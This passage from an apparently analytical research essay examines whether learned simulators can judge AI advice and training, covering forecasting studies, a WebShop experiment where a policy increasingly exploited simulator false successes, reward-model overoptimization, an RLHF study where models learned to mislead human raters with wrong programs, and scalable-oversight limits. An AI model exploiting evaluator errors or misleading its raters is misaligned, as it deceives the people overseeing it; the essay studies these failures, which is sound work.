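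The last column shows the more serious problem. If the simulator gives the bad case a probability of 1%, its average settles at $0.99 - 0.05 = 0.94$, and no number of rollouts corrects it. Running more rollouts even makes the result worse. With ten, there is a 10% chance that a disaster appears and leads the evaluator to reject the worse option. With thirty, the evaluator almost always chooses that option, and has thirty rollouts that appear to support the choice.

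Instead of reading thousands of rollouts, an evaluator could ask the model for one account of the good case, one of the bad, and a probability for each. If the probabilities were right, the two accounts would be just as useful. So the simulation's value depends mostly on whether the model's probabilities are more accurate than the evaluator's.

### Where models forecast better than people

On public events, the best bots often forecast about as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting site, with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance ($p = 0.935$). In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points. Choosing the right bots still mattered, since a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals.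 Four of the ten professionals also individually outscored every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, came to a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records. But the people who rate chatbot answers are seldom superforecasters, so a comparison with the general public is more relevant. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, language models had already passed the average public forecaster by October 2025. If the advice depends on whether the employer in Leeds will announce layoffs within a year, a good model's forecast is probably better than an ordinary rater's.

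Predicting the results of experiments comes closer to judging advice, because experiments measure what an action changes. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the size of the effects. She used only papers whose results appeared after each model's training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a baseline that used the average effect from the other papers as its prediction.

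The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. Repeating the same request produced nearly the same forecasts, with an average correlation of 97%, so asking the same model again adds little information.

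Vivalt compared the models with simple statistical rules, not with people, so her results don't show that a model would beat a rater. The studies also came with detailed written plans, and models tended to do better when the plans were longer, so they may do worse for a user who asks about Leeds and supplies only two sentences.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested something more like a user model. They had language models play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments on individuals and groups. The simulated participants responded to the treatments in the same direction as people had, but the simulated effects could be the wrong size. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the simulations to choose which experiments to run, and they may be accurate enough for that. But for a gamble like the one above, an error in the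 size of an effect can reverse the choice even when the direction is right.

Models do less well in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), they correctly predicted 14% to 26% of experimental outcomes, against about 20% for human experts. The experts were better at recognizing which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 80% of the time on outcomes they considered predictable without running the experiment, and about 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable. The models were right around 20% of the time however confident they were. An evaluator needs to know when to trust a simulation in order to weight it properly, so a simulator with this flaw would be hard to use even if its average accuracy matched the experts'. The newer models in Vivalt's study were much better at judging their own predictions in economics, so the problem may be specific to the natural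 sciences or to the models available when the benchmark came out in April 2026.

### Where models trail the experts

Judging research proposals resembles judging advice, since a proposal's value depends on what would happen if someone carried it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice in 60% of 92 pairs. *TASTE* estimates that another expert would match it 77% of the time. Every other model performed close to chance.

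Models made errors partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Reversing the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

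The human agreement figure depends on which judgements it includes. Ten researchers first scored the proposals alone and agreed with colleagues only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their scores in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. It reached 77% on the final set of proposal pairs, in which one proposal led by at least two points out of five. A single expert's first impression, which is what ordinary feedback collects, was therefore hardly more reliable than the models. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement also objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

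Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the labels record which projects experts preferred, not which would have succeeded. A model's predictions could in principle differ from the experts' preferences and be right. But anyone using a simulator to help these experts would need a reason to think its output included something they had missed, and a 60% match with their preferences doesn't provide one.

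### Forecasting an event and forecasting the effect of advice

Judging advice requires comparing what will happen if the user follows it with what will happen if she doesn't, and a forecaster can be good at predicting events but useless at this comparison. Suppose that 64% of the variation in people's well-being next year comes from their temperament and existing circumstances, and the rest from the option they choose. A simulator that captures only temperament and circumstances will predict the same well-being for each user whether she moves to Leeds or stays. Its predictions will correlate with real outcomes at 0.8, which would be an excellent result in a forecasting contest, but they won't help anyone choose between the options.

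Asking "how happy will she be if she moves?" doesn't fully solve this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from elections. If the Democrats win, a bad economy may be more likely the following year, but perhaps only because a bad economy helped them win. Similarly, people who move to Leeds may do well because the people who move are those with good offers. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that models were still behind the best human forecasters.

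A forecast about advice is also hard to check, because the user lives through only one of the two futures. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by asking models about computer games and a simulated epidemic. They could replay a game 1,000 times from a saved point to see how often each outcome occurred, or replay the epidemic with and without a vaccine.

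In Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilizations, 24 models made forecasts, learned one true fact about what happened later, and then forecast again. Where the fact mattered, they moved their forecasts in the right direction about 90% of the time, but they misjudged how far, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. None of the models beat a rule that ignored the new fact and used the average from other games. They did better with the epidemic, where every model that answered all the questions beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But when there was no vaccine, only 7 of the 24 beat standard epidemic equations given the same report. For some questions, an evaluator will learn more from a simulator that runs an established model than from one that writes a plausible story.

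These results probably understate what the best models can do, since Lee and colleagues used the lowest available reasoning setting wherever they had a choice. The models also saw only a written summary of each game, while the replays started from its full state. Someone asking a chatbot about Leeds gives it much less detail than those summaries did.

The errors also ran in consistent directions, so more rollouts would not remove them. In a city-building game, every model overestimated rare events, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30% when the average true probability was 1.5%. In the earlier gamble, if the true probability of the bad case were 5%, the advice would be worth 0.7, more than the sure 0.5. A simulator that put that probability at 10% would value the advice at 0.4, and the evaluator would reject a good plan.

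## What happens to simulator errors as a model trains against them?

A policy can exploit an error that is always in the same direction, like the overestimated chance of rare events in the city-building game. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this exploitation in an online shop that they could either simulate or actually run.

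### A shop that can check its own simulator

WebShop is a benchmark in which an AI agent shops on an imitation retail site. The agent might be told to buy a blue short-sleeved shirt in size medium for under \$50. It has 15 actions to search, open product pages, select options and buy. Mao and colleagues counted only *strict success*, a purchase that meets every requirement. An agent that finds the right item but doesn't select the required size fails.

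The WebShop program supplies the ground truth. It holds a catalogue of 1,000 products, carries out each action and scores the purchase. The simulator is a language model that imitates this program. It reads the episode so far, writes the page that the agent's next action would produce, and predicts whether the purchase succeeds. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the simulator by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 70,000 shopping episodes played by GPT-4o, including failed ones.

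This is harder than the world model's task in *RLHS*, because the simulator has no listing to work from. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) says WebShop is especially hard to simulate because each search can return different products, so the simulator has to invent a consistent catalogue. Li and colleagues' simulator exactly matched the program's next response 79% of the time, compared with more than 99% for a simulator trained the same way for ALFWorld, the household game.

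Mao and colleagues trained one policy entirely on the simulator's feedback and another entirely on feedback from the program, called real feedback below. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In separate experiments, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) found that this model succeeded on 7.8% of WebShop tasks before training.

### How a wrong label reaches the policy

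The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times.
2. The simulator or the real program labels each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. GRPO converts each label $r_i$ into an *advantage*, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the group's average label and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation.
4. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive advantages more likely, and those in attempts with negative advantages less likely.

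If all eight labels are the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. A wrong label therefore matters only if it changes how the attempts compare with each other.

In one task, the agent had to buy grey women's shorts with an elastic closure and faux fur. The simulator labelled all eight attempts as successes, but all failed when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real program. Correcting the labels would not have affected training, because the advantages are zero whether all eight attempts are labelled successes or failures.

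Another task was to buy a 3.5-ounce product for meat or seafood costing less than \$20. In several attempts the model bought a suitable meat rub, but in one it bought a children's protein shake. The simulator labelled that attempt a success, which gave it an advantage of +0.24. With the correct label, the attempt's advantage was −1.64. Correcting this one label changed the advantages in the group by 0.82 on average.

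The simulated page for the shake listed a price of \$100 and only 8- and 16-ounce packs. An evaluator who read that page would have rejected the purchase, but this experiment used the simulator's own verdict as the reward, with no separate evaluator. Simulated hindsight includes an evaluator, who could catch such errors when the simulated events contradict their favorable outcome.

Harmless errors like the one with the shorts were rare. Mao and colleagues took nine policies from different runs and stages of training and replayed 9,216 of their simulated attempts in the real program. The simulator mislabelled 4.4% to 14.0% of attempts, depending on the policy. Of the 434 groups with at least one wrong label, 422 had wrong advantages as a result.

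In a separate set of 512 attempts, the options on the simulated page differed from the real ones in 456, but only 11 of the final labels were wrong.

### False successes more than tripled

The table shows both policies' success in the real program on 200 test tasks. The last two columns count the simulator's errors per 1,024 attempts at other tasks by the policy that trained on its feedback. A dash means Mao and colleagues report no measurement.

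| Updates | Success after real feedback | Success after simulated feedback | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37.0% | 29.5% | 37 | 8 |
| 60 | 52.0% | 48.5% | 118 | 11 |
| 75 | – | – | 131 | 12 |
| 90 | 66.0% | 41.5% | – | – |
| 120 | 65.0% | 51.5% | – | – |
| 150 | 63.5% | 56.5% | – | – |

The simulator stayed the same throughout, so the increase in false successes came from changes in the policy's behaviour. Exploitation would produce this pattern, because training reinforces behaviour that earns false successes and discourages behaviour that leads to false failures, so only false successes multiply. Part of the increase may have occurred because the policy completed more purchases, which gave the simulator more of them to misjudge. But this probably doesn't explain all of it, since false successes more than tripled between updates 30 and 60 while real successes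 rose by less than two thirds.

Li and colleagues had tested the same simulator with seven agents that had not trained on it. On average, those agents succeeded in 21.8% of simulated episodes, and in 20.1% when the researchers replayed their actions in the real program. The simulator overstated their success by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for Mao's policy at update 30 and 11.6 at update 75. The agents and tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that testing a simulator on other agents is a poor way to predict its accuracy for an agent trained against it.

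In this shop, the simulator's errors grew under training, but training on it almost doubled real success between updates 30 and 150, probably because most labels were still correct. Even at update 75, the simulator labelled 86% of attempts correctly.

How much the simulator's errors lower performance is less certain. The final gap of 7 points is 14 tasks out of 200, and it comes from one training run with each kind of feedback. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* reports three GRPO runs with real feedback that varied by about 3.7 points. If single runs vary that much here too, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, so chance could produce a gap of 7. However, the run with simulated feedback was behind at every measurement, so the errors probably do lower performance somewhat.

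### Correcting one kind of error

False successes also distorted training more than false failures did. Across the nine policies, correcting only false successes would have removed 72% to 90% of the total error in the advantages.

Mao and colleagues tested this by continuing to train the policy that had already received 75 simulated updates. In a random half of the groups, they corrected false failures, false successes, both or neither. At update 150, the success rate was 45.0% with no correction, 52.5% with false failures corrected and 60.5% with false successes corrected.

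Comparing against the 45.0% run overstates how much the correction helped. All these runs also used the paper's "history treatment", in which the researchers ran each action in the real program as well. The simulator predicted the next page from that real history, while the agent still saw only simulated pages. Ordinary simulator training without this treatment reached 56.5%, so the treatment seems to have hurt performance, perhaps because the agent and the simulator were working from different pages. Correcting false successes gained 4 points over ordinary simulator training, compared with 15.5 over the 45.0% run.

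Correcting both kinds of error gave 55.0%, worse than correcting false successes alone. It is hard to see why more accurate labels would hurt, so the gap may mostly reflect variation between single runs.

### Using some real feedback

Real feedback is slower and more expensive than simulated feedback, so Mao and colleagues also tried mixing the two. Three runs started with 30 updates of real feedback and then used each source for half of the remaining groups. After 150 updates, the success rate was 64.5% when the share of real feedback decreased over time, 67.0% when it increased, and 68.5% when it stayed at half. All three beat both unmixed runs, although they used real feedback for only 60% of their groups.

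Mao and colleagues conclude that real and simulated feedback are complementary. That may be right, but the run that ended at 68.5% had been at 52.5% only 30 updates earlier, and the run with only real feedback had reached 66.0% after using the same number of real groups. A safer conclusion is that simulated feedback replaced 40% of the real feedback with little or no loss in performance.

It takes less work to train in the simulator and check only some of its labels, by replaying the recorded actions in the real program. Suppose there is time to check four of the 16 groups in each update. Choosing the four with the most likely errors could use up checks on groups like the one with the shorts, where corrections change nothing. Mao and colleagues instead chose the groups whose advantages a check was most likely to change. A simple text classifier estimated each attempt's chance of real success.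 From those estimates, they drew 128 sets of possible labels for each group and calculated how far, on average, these sets would move the advantages.

Starting from the policy after 75 simulated updates, this method reached 61.0% at update 120, compared with 59.5% for choosing groups to check by likely error and 53.5% for choosing them at random.

The gain of 7.5 points over random checks comes from a single seed, meaning one random starting point for training, and the random run was probably unlucky. Another random run from the same starting policy checked half as many groups and reached 62.0%. When Mao and colleagues trained from scratch with three seeds, choosing checks by their expected effect gained 2.5 points on average, with a gain for every seed. In a comparison they fixed in advance, using 500 fresh tasks and a variant of the training method, the gain was 2.0 points, which could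 easily be chance ($p = 0.302$). Choosing checks well probably helps, but only by two or three points.

The checks may have done more to limit exploitation. With random checks, false successes rose from 79 per 1,024 attempts at update 60 to 111 at update 120, compared with a rise from 62 to 65 with the chosen checks. But the classifier needed its own labels, and collecting the standard set took up to 99,197 replayed actions, almost three times as many as the checks in a full training run. A much smaller set took less than a tenth as many and did at least as well in the one run that used it.

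Mao's variant of the training method came from Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), who used a language model to predict the results of machine-learning experiments instead of running them. They proved a bound on how far training can fall short of the best possible policy. Random and consistent errors each add a term to this bound, and the term for consistent errors doesn't shrink with more training. They remedied this by running about 10% of the groups for real and using the results to recalibrate the simulator's scores. Training was then three to four times faster than training on real results alone, and at least as effective.

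All of these methods need real outcomes during training. WebShop can supply one in moments, but the outcome of the move to Leeds would take a year or more to emerge.

### When the simulator has never seen a failure

In ALFWorld, Mao and colleagues found that the simulator produced 97 false failures and 45 false successes, so a method that looked only for false successes would have missed most of the errors. But they examined only one policy at one stage of training, so the figures don't show whether false successes were increasing there too.

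*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports an attempt to rebuild a simulator for a four-legged robot from 10,000 rows of recorded movement. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on recordings held back for testing. Yet policies trained in one type of rebuilt simulator fell in all 80 physics-based test episodes, after falling in at most 0.2% of episodes inside that simulator. The recordings contained no falls, so the simulators had no examples of what leads to one. The policies had also moved into situations far from anything in the data.

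The WebShop simulator had learned from failed purchases as well as successful ones, which may be one reason training on it worked. A simulator for career advice would also need to learn from moves that went badly.

### The same pressure on learned reward models

Researchers have studied this problem for longer in reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the score from the large one, which they treated as the truth. For best-of-$n$ selection, the true score followed

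$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and then falls. Halving $\beta$ would double both the distance that the policy can safely move and the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave better true scores, and so did more comparisons.

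However, the benefit of more data grows slowly. According to Aouad and colleagues, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise that gain by about 22%. They also conclude that developers should let the policy move further from its starting point only as the data grows, because moving too far for the amount of data risks overoptimisation.

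Newer reward methods show the same rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes policies trained on rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). In a medical task, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a reward model with an expert model's latest scores. Each update realigned the reward model with the expert, but the policy overoptimised against it again within 200 steps. A version that also learned from the expert's written feedback held up significantly better.

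*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward can also produce steady improvement, or a decline followed by recovery, depending on which behaviours the reward's errors favour. Success in the simulated WebShop run dipped at update 90 and was still rising at update 150, but the run may have been too short to reach a lasting decline.

### The same pressure on human raters

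In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in people. Human ratings were too expensive to use throughout training, so they trained models on automatic stand-ins for raters and then asked people to judge the results. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, which raters had ten minutes to test.

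Training made people approve the models' work more often, but barely made the work more correct. The table shows how often raters accepted wrong answers.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

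The programming result is the most relevant to simulators. In a pilot study, raters had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing two such tests. The model learned to exploit this imitation, and the same tricks worked on people. It produced wrong programs that passed all the tests real raters wrote, although it had never seen those tests.

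In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. In the question-answering task, the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. These faults gave the model being trained little chance to learn to answer correctly, so it is not surprising that it learned to be persuasive.

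Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, but restored the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

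So the rates in the table are poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does to raters. The corrected experiment suggests that training produces better answers when both the evaluator and the policy have the facts they need. The shopper who rated a chatbot without seeing the listings lacked those facts.

The WebShop simulator accepted about 5% of failed attempts at update 30 and 22% at update 60, assuming the policy succeeded as often in the error audit as on the test tasks. These rates are lower than those of Wen's raters, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to show that simulators are harder to fool.

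A fair comparison would require training one policy on human ratings and another on a simulator's feedback, using the same task, and checking both against real outcomes. None of these studies did this. Mao and colleagues compared a simulator with the truth, and Wen and colleagues compared raters with the truth. *RLHS* came closest because it compared immediate ratings with simulated hindsight on the same shopping tasks, but a language model gave the ratings in both conditions.

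## Do simulators improve as fast as the models they judge?

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to "scale favorably" as AI improves, because more accurate world models will give evaluators better-grounded outcomes. They add that these models must be highly capable but "not necessarily aligned". For example, a model that can predict how a move to Leeds will turn out is useful as a simulator even if nobody would trust its advice on whether to move.

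Human raters forecast about as well this year as last, while the advice they rate keeps getting more sophisticated. Simulators do improve, at least at forecasting public events, where the best bots caught up with professional forecasters in little more than a year.

But the policy improves too. A stronger policy searches more widely and finds answers unlike any that developers tested the simulator on. The WebShop simulator became less accurate in this way within a single training run. The same can happen from one generation of models to the next, but developers can then replace the simulator too.

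### What keeping pace requires

A simulator keeps pace if it stays accurate on what the policy produces now. Write $\pi_t$ for the policy at time $t$, $V(y)$ for the true value of an output $y$ and $\hat{V}_t(y)$ for its simulated value. The quantity to watch is

$$\rho_t = \operatorname{corr}_{\,y \sim \pi_t}\big(\hat{V}_t(y),\, V(y)\big)$$

A benchmark measures the same correlation, or a similar one, on a fixed set of outputs, so a simulator's benchmark score can rise every year while $\rho_t$ falls.

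This can happen even if the new outputs are no harder to simulate than the old ones. Suppose the true values of a policy's answers have a standard deviation of 1 and the simulator adds unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 1.33, so that $\rho = 0.6$. The next policy makes fewer blunders, so the standard deviation of its answers' true values falls to 0.5. If the simulator's errors stay the same size, $\rho$ drops to 0.35. To get back to 0.6, the simulator's errors must also halve.

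So the errors have to shrink as fast as the differences between the answers being compared. Telling an invented 8K television from a real one takes little accuracy, but telling two honest, well-researched plans for a move to Leeds apart takes a lot. (If a stronger policy instead proposes bolder plans, its answers may vary more in value, which would help, but bold plans are probably also harder to simulate.)

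I know of no study that has tracked $\rho_t$ across several generations of policies. The available evidence comes from fixed tests of many old and new simulators, which can show whether simulators are improving at all.

### Simulated users

Researchers can check a user model by putting real people in its place. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people role-play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

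They combined the results into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It averages six equally weighted scores: four for how the customers talk, one for how often the agent succeeds with them, and one for how they rate it afterwards. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

Real customers used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's messages. The simulated customers were also politer, gave more information at the start and complained less, which made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the real customers and up to 77.8% of the simulated ones.

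The simulated customers' ratings were also too positive. GPT-5.1 scored the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human, on a scale two points wide, and 0.83 points higher on whether they would use it again. It scored the agent slightly lower than people did on whether the agent had completed the task.

The table shows how the index changed across generations in three families of models.

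| Family | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.5-turbo: 62.1 | 4o: 71.2 | 5: 72.4 | 5.1: 73.5 |
| Gemini | 2.0 Flash: 74.7 | 2.5 Flash: 61.9 | 3 Flash: 62.4 | 3.1 Pro: 61.7 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 61.8 | 3.5 Sonnet: 66.0 | 3.7 Sonnet: 60.3 | Sonnet 4: 62.0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that, outside the GPT series, more capable models are not reliably more faithful simulators. Even within the GPT series, most of the gain in fidelity came with GPT-4o. The 2.3 points gained since then are not much more than the variation between groups of participants.

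The index may exaggerate the Gemini decline because it scores each conversational habit by the ratio of two rates, so a rare habit counts as much as a common one. In a subset of 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini in 0.0%, so GPT-5-mini scored about zero on that habit even though the difference hardly matters.

The agent's success rate is more relevant to simulated hindsight, because it reflects how the conversation ended. Zhou and colleagues measured the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The gap between groups of people was 0.081. For simulators, it was 0.339 with GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.096 with GPT-4o and 0.172 with GPT-5.1, so the newest GPT model did worse than one from two generations earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human figure despite its low index. Agreement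 with people's ratings didn't improve with newer models either, and Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest models in the study, scored highest.

One likely reason is that developers train these models to be patient, thorough and polite, as a good assistant should be, but customers often aren't. Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't fix this. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

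Newer models do better on another measure. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had 24 simulators pursue the same goals as the users in 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They grouped the conversations by user behaviour and compared how often each kind occurred among real and simulated users. Identical distributions would have a divergence of 0, and two sets of real users had a divergence of 0.028 for coding. The best general-purpose models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.246, and GPT-5.4, at 0.248. Size helped consistently in only two model families, and Llama's 8B model was closer to real users than its 70B model.

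Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best simulators here but among the worst in the customer-service study. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, came last of 31 in that study, yet its 0.247 for coding matches the leaders here. A simulator's fidelity evidently depends heavily on the setting and the measure, so a developer can't learn much from either result about how well a model would simulate someone deciding whether to take a job.

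### A new simulator also changes the scale

Upgrading the simulator can make a policy look better or worse even when the policy hasn't changed. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks and varied only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with the newer Sonnet 4.5. Its success rates with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking as the customer fell in between. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of a policy could mistake that 9-point difference for an improvement in the policy.

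Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether the newer simulator was more accurate or had seen the benchmark during training. They compared simulated customers with real people on 18 of the tasks, but used only GPT-4o as the simulator. GPT-4o made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. Some of that difference is regression to the mean, because five failures in a row don't prove that a task is impossible. But on tasks with 60% simulated success, only 39.0% of the conversations with people succeeded.

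The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. User models could improve on average without reducing a difference like this between groups.

### Simulated environments

World models have made clearer progress, though unevenly. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 histories of actions in software, business tools, games, science problems and dialogues. Each model had to predict how the environment would respond to one further action, and the researchers carried out that action to get the right answer.

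The table gives success rates for some of the models. The last two columns separate actions that change nothing, such as looking up a record, from actions that also change something they don't name, such as a deletion that invalidates other records.

| Model | Released in 2026 | All tasks | Action changes nothing | Action changes something unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 25.2% | 57.6% | 5.9% |
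| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 23.7% | 56.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | 25.0% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 49.6% | 76.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | August | 23.2% | 58.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | August | 25.3% | 57.6% | 5.6% |

OpenAI's scores barely moved between April and GPT-6 Sol, then doubled with GPT-6 Astra. The effect of size is harder to judge because developers seldom publish the size of their best models. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model beat the cheaper Flash Next by only 2 points. Anthropic's trend is unclear because several Claude models refused many of the tasks. Opus 5.5 came third overall but refused 41% of them. Models built specifically as simulators did poorly, and one from Patronus AI, the company behind the benchmark, came 19th.

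Astra's result supports the optimistic view that simulators improve as fast as the models they judge, because a very capable general model was also by far the best world model, without a separate breakthrough in simulation. But a policy built on Astra would have had no equally good simulator except Astra itself.

One task shows what the weaker models got wrong. A request to change a resource's status needed enough weighted votes from its sponsors. The weights depended on a number that earlier actions had set and then changed 49 times, but the history never displayed it. Astra calculated the number as 89 and correctly allowed the first request. Grok 4.6, which came second overall, got 262 but then correctly computed the weights, the status and a refusal from that wrong number, so an evaluator would see nothing wrong with such a prediction.

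A move to Leeds also changes many things that nobody mentioned, such as who visits an ill father during the week. The low scores in the last column are therefore worrying, but they somewhat overstate the difficulty. Most of those tasks are long artificial audits in which one wrong value in a long record makes the whole prediction count as a failure. World models do much better in environments with compact and regular states. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the near-perfect single-step accuracy in ALFWorld also held in a science game.

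Saban and colleagues warn that even a high score would not show that a simulator is reliable for training. Each task tests one step after a correct history, whereas a simulator in use has to build on its own predictions. If each step were right 99% of the time and errors were independent and never corrected, only about 61% of 50-step simulations would be free of error. The histories are also fixed, so the tasks do not test the simulator against a policy that learns to exploit its mistakes.

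### How large a gap can an overseer bridge?

If the simulator falls behind, the damage depends on how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this for weaker models that supervise stronger ones. It treats oversight as a game and gives both sides Elo ratings, as in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points. The paper also estimates how performance in four games rises with a model's general capability.

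They also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model vets a somewhat stronger one, which then vets the next. When the final model was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game about spotting liars), 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% for a war game. The estimates were lower for even stronger final models.

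The differences between games matter more here than any single figure. Oversight worked far better in debate than in the other games, so the effect of a capability gap depends on the game. The two sides in these games also compete directly, much as a policy does with a user model or evaluator that reads its arguments. A world model given only "the shopper bought B" isn't competing with the policy, so a gap in general capability should hurt it less. It can still lack knowledge that the policy has, and it will then misjudge advice that relies on that knowledge.

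### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Developers can close the gap by using a simulator as capable as the policy. But two equally capable models may be wrong about the same things. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A later audit, described in *Three Ceilings* (2026), similarly found that stronger dependence between a judge and the model it judges was associated with excessive approval.

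Rising similarity doesn't by itself mean that more errors get through. Suppose the policy is wrong about a fraction $e_p$ of yes-or-no facts and the simulator about a fraction $e_s$, and let $\phi$ be the correlation between their errors. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_p e_s + \phi\sqrt{e_p(1-e_p)\,e_s(1-e_s)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.25 between models' errors in their written answers. At that correlation, a policy that is wrong 20% of the time and a simulator that is wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong 5% of the time, compared with 2% if their errors were independent.

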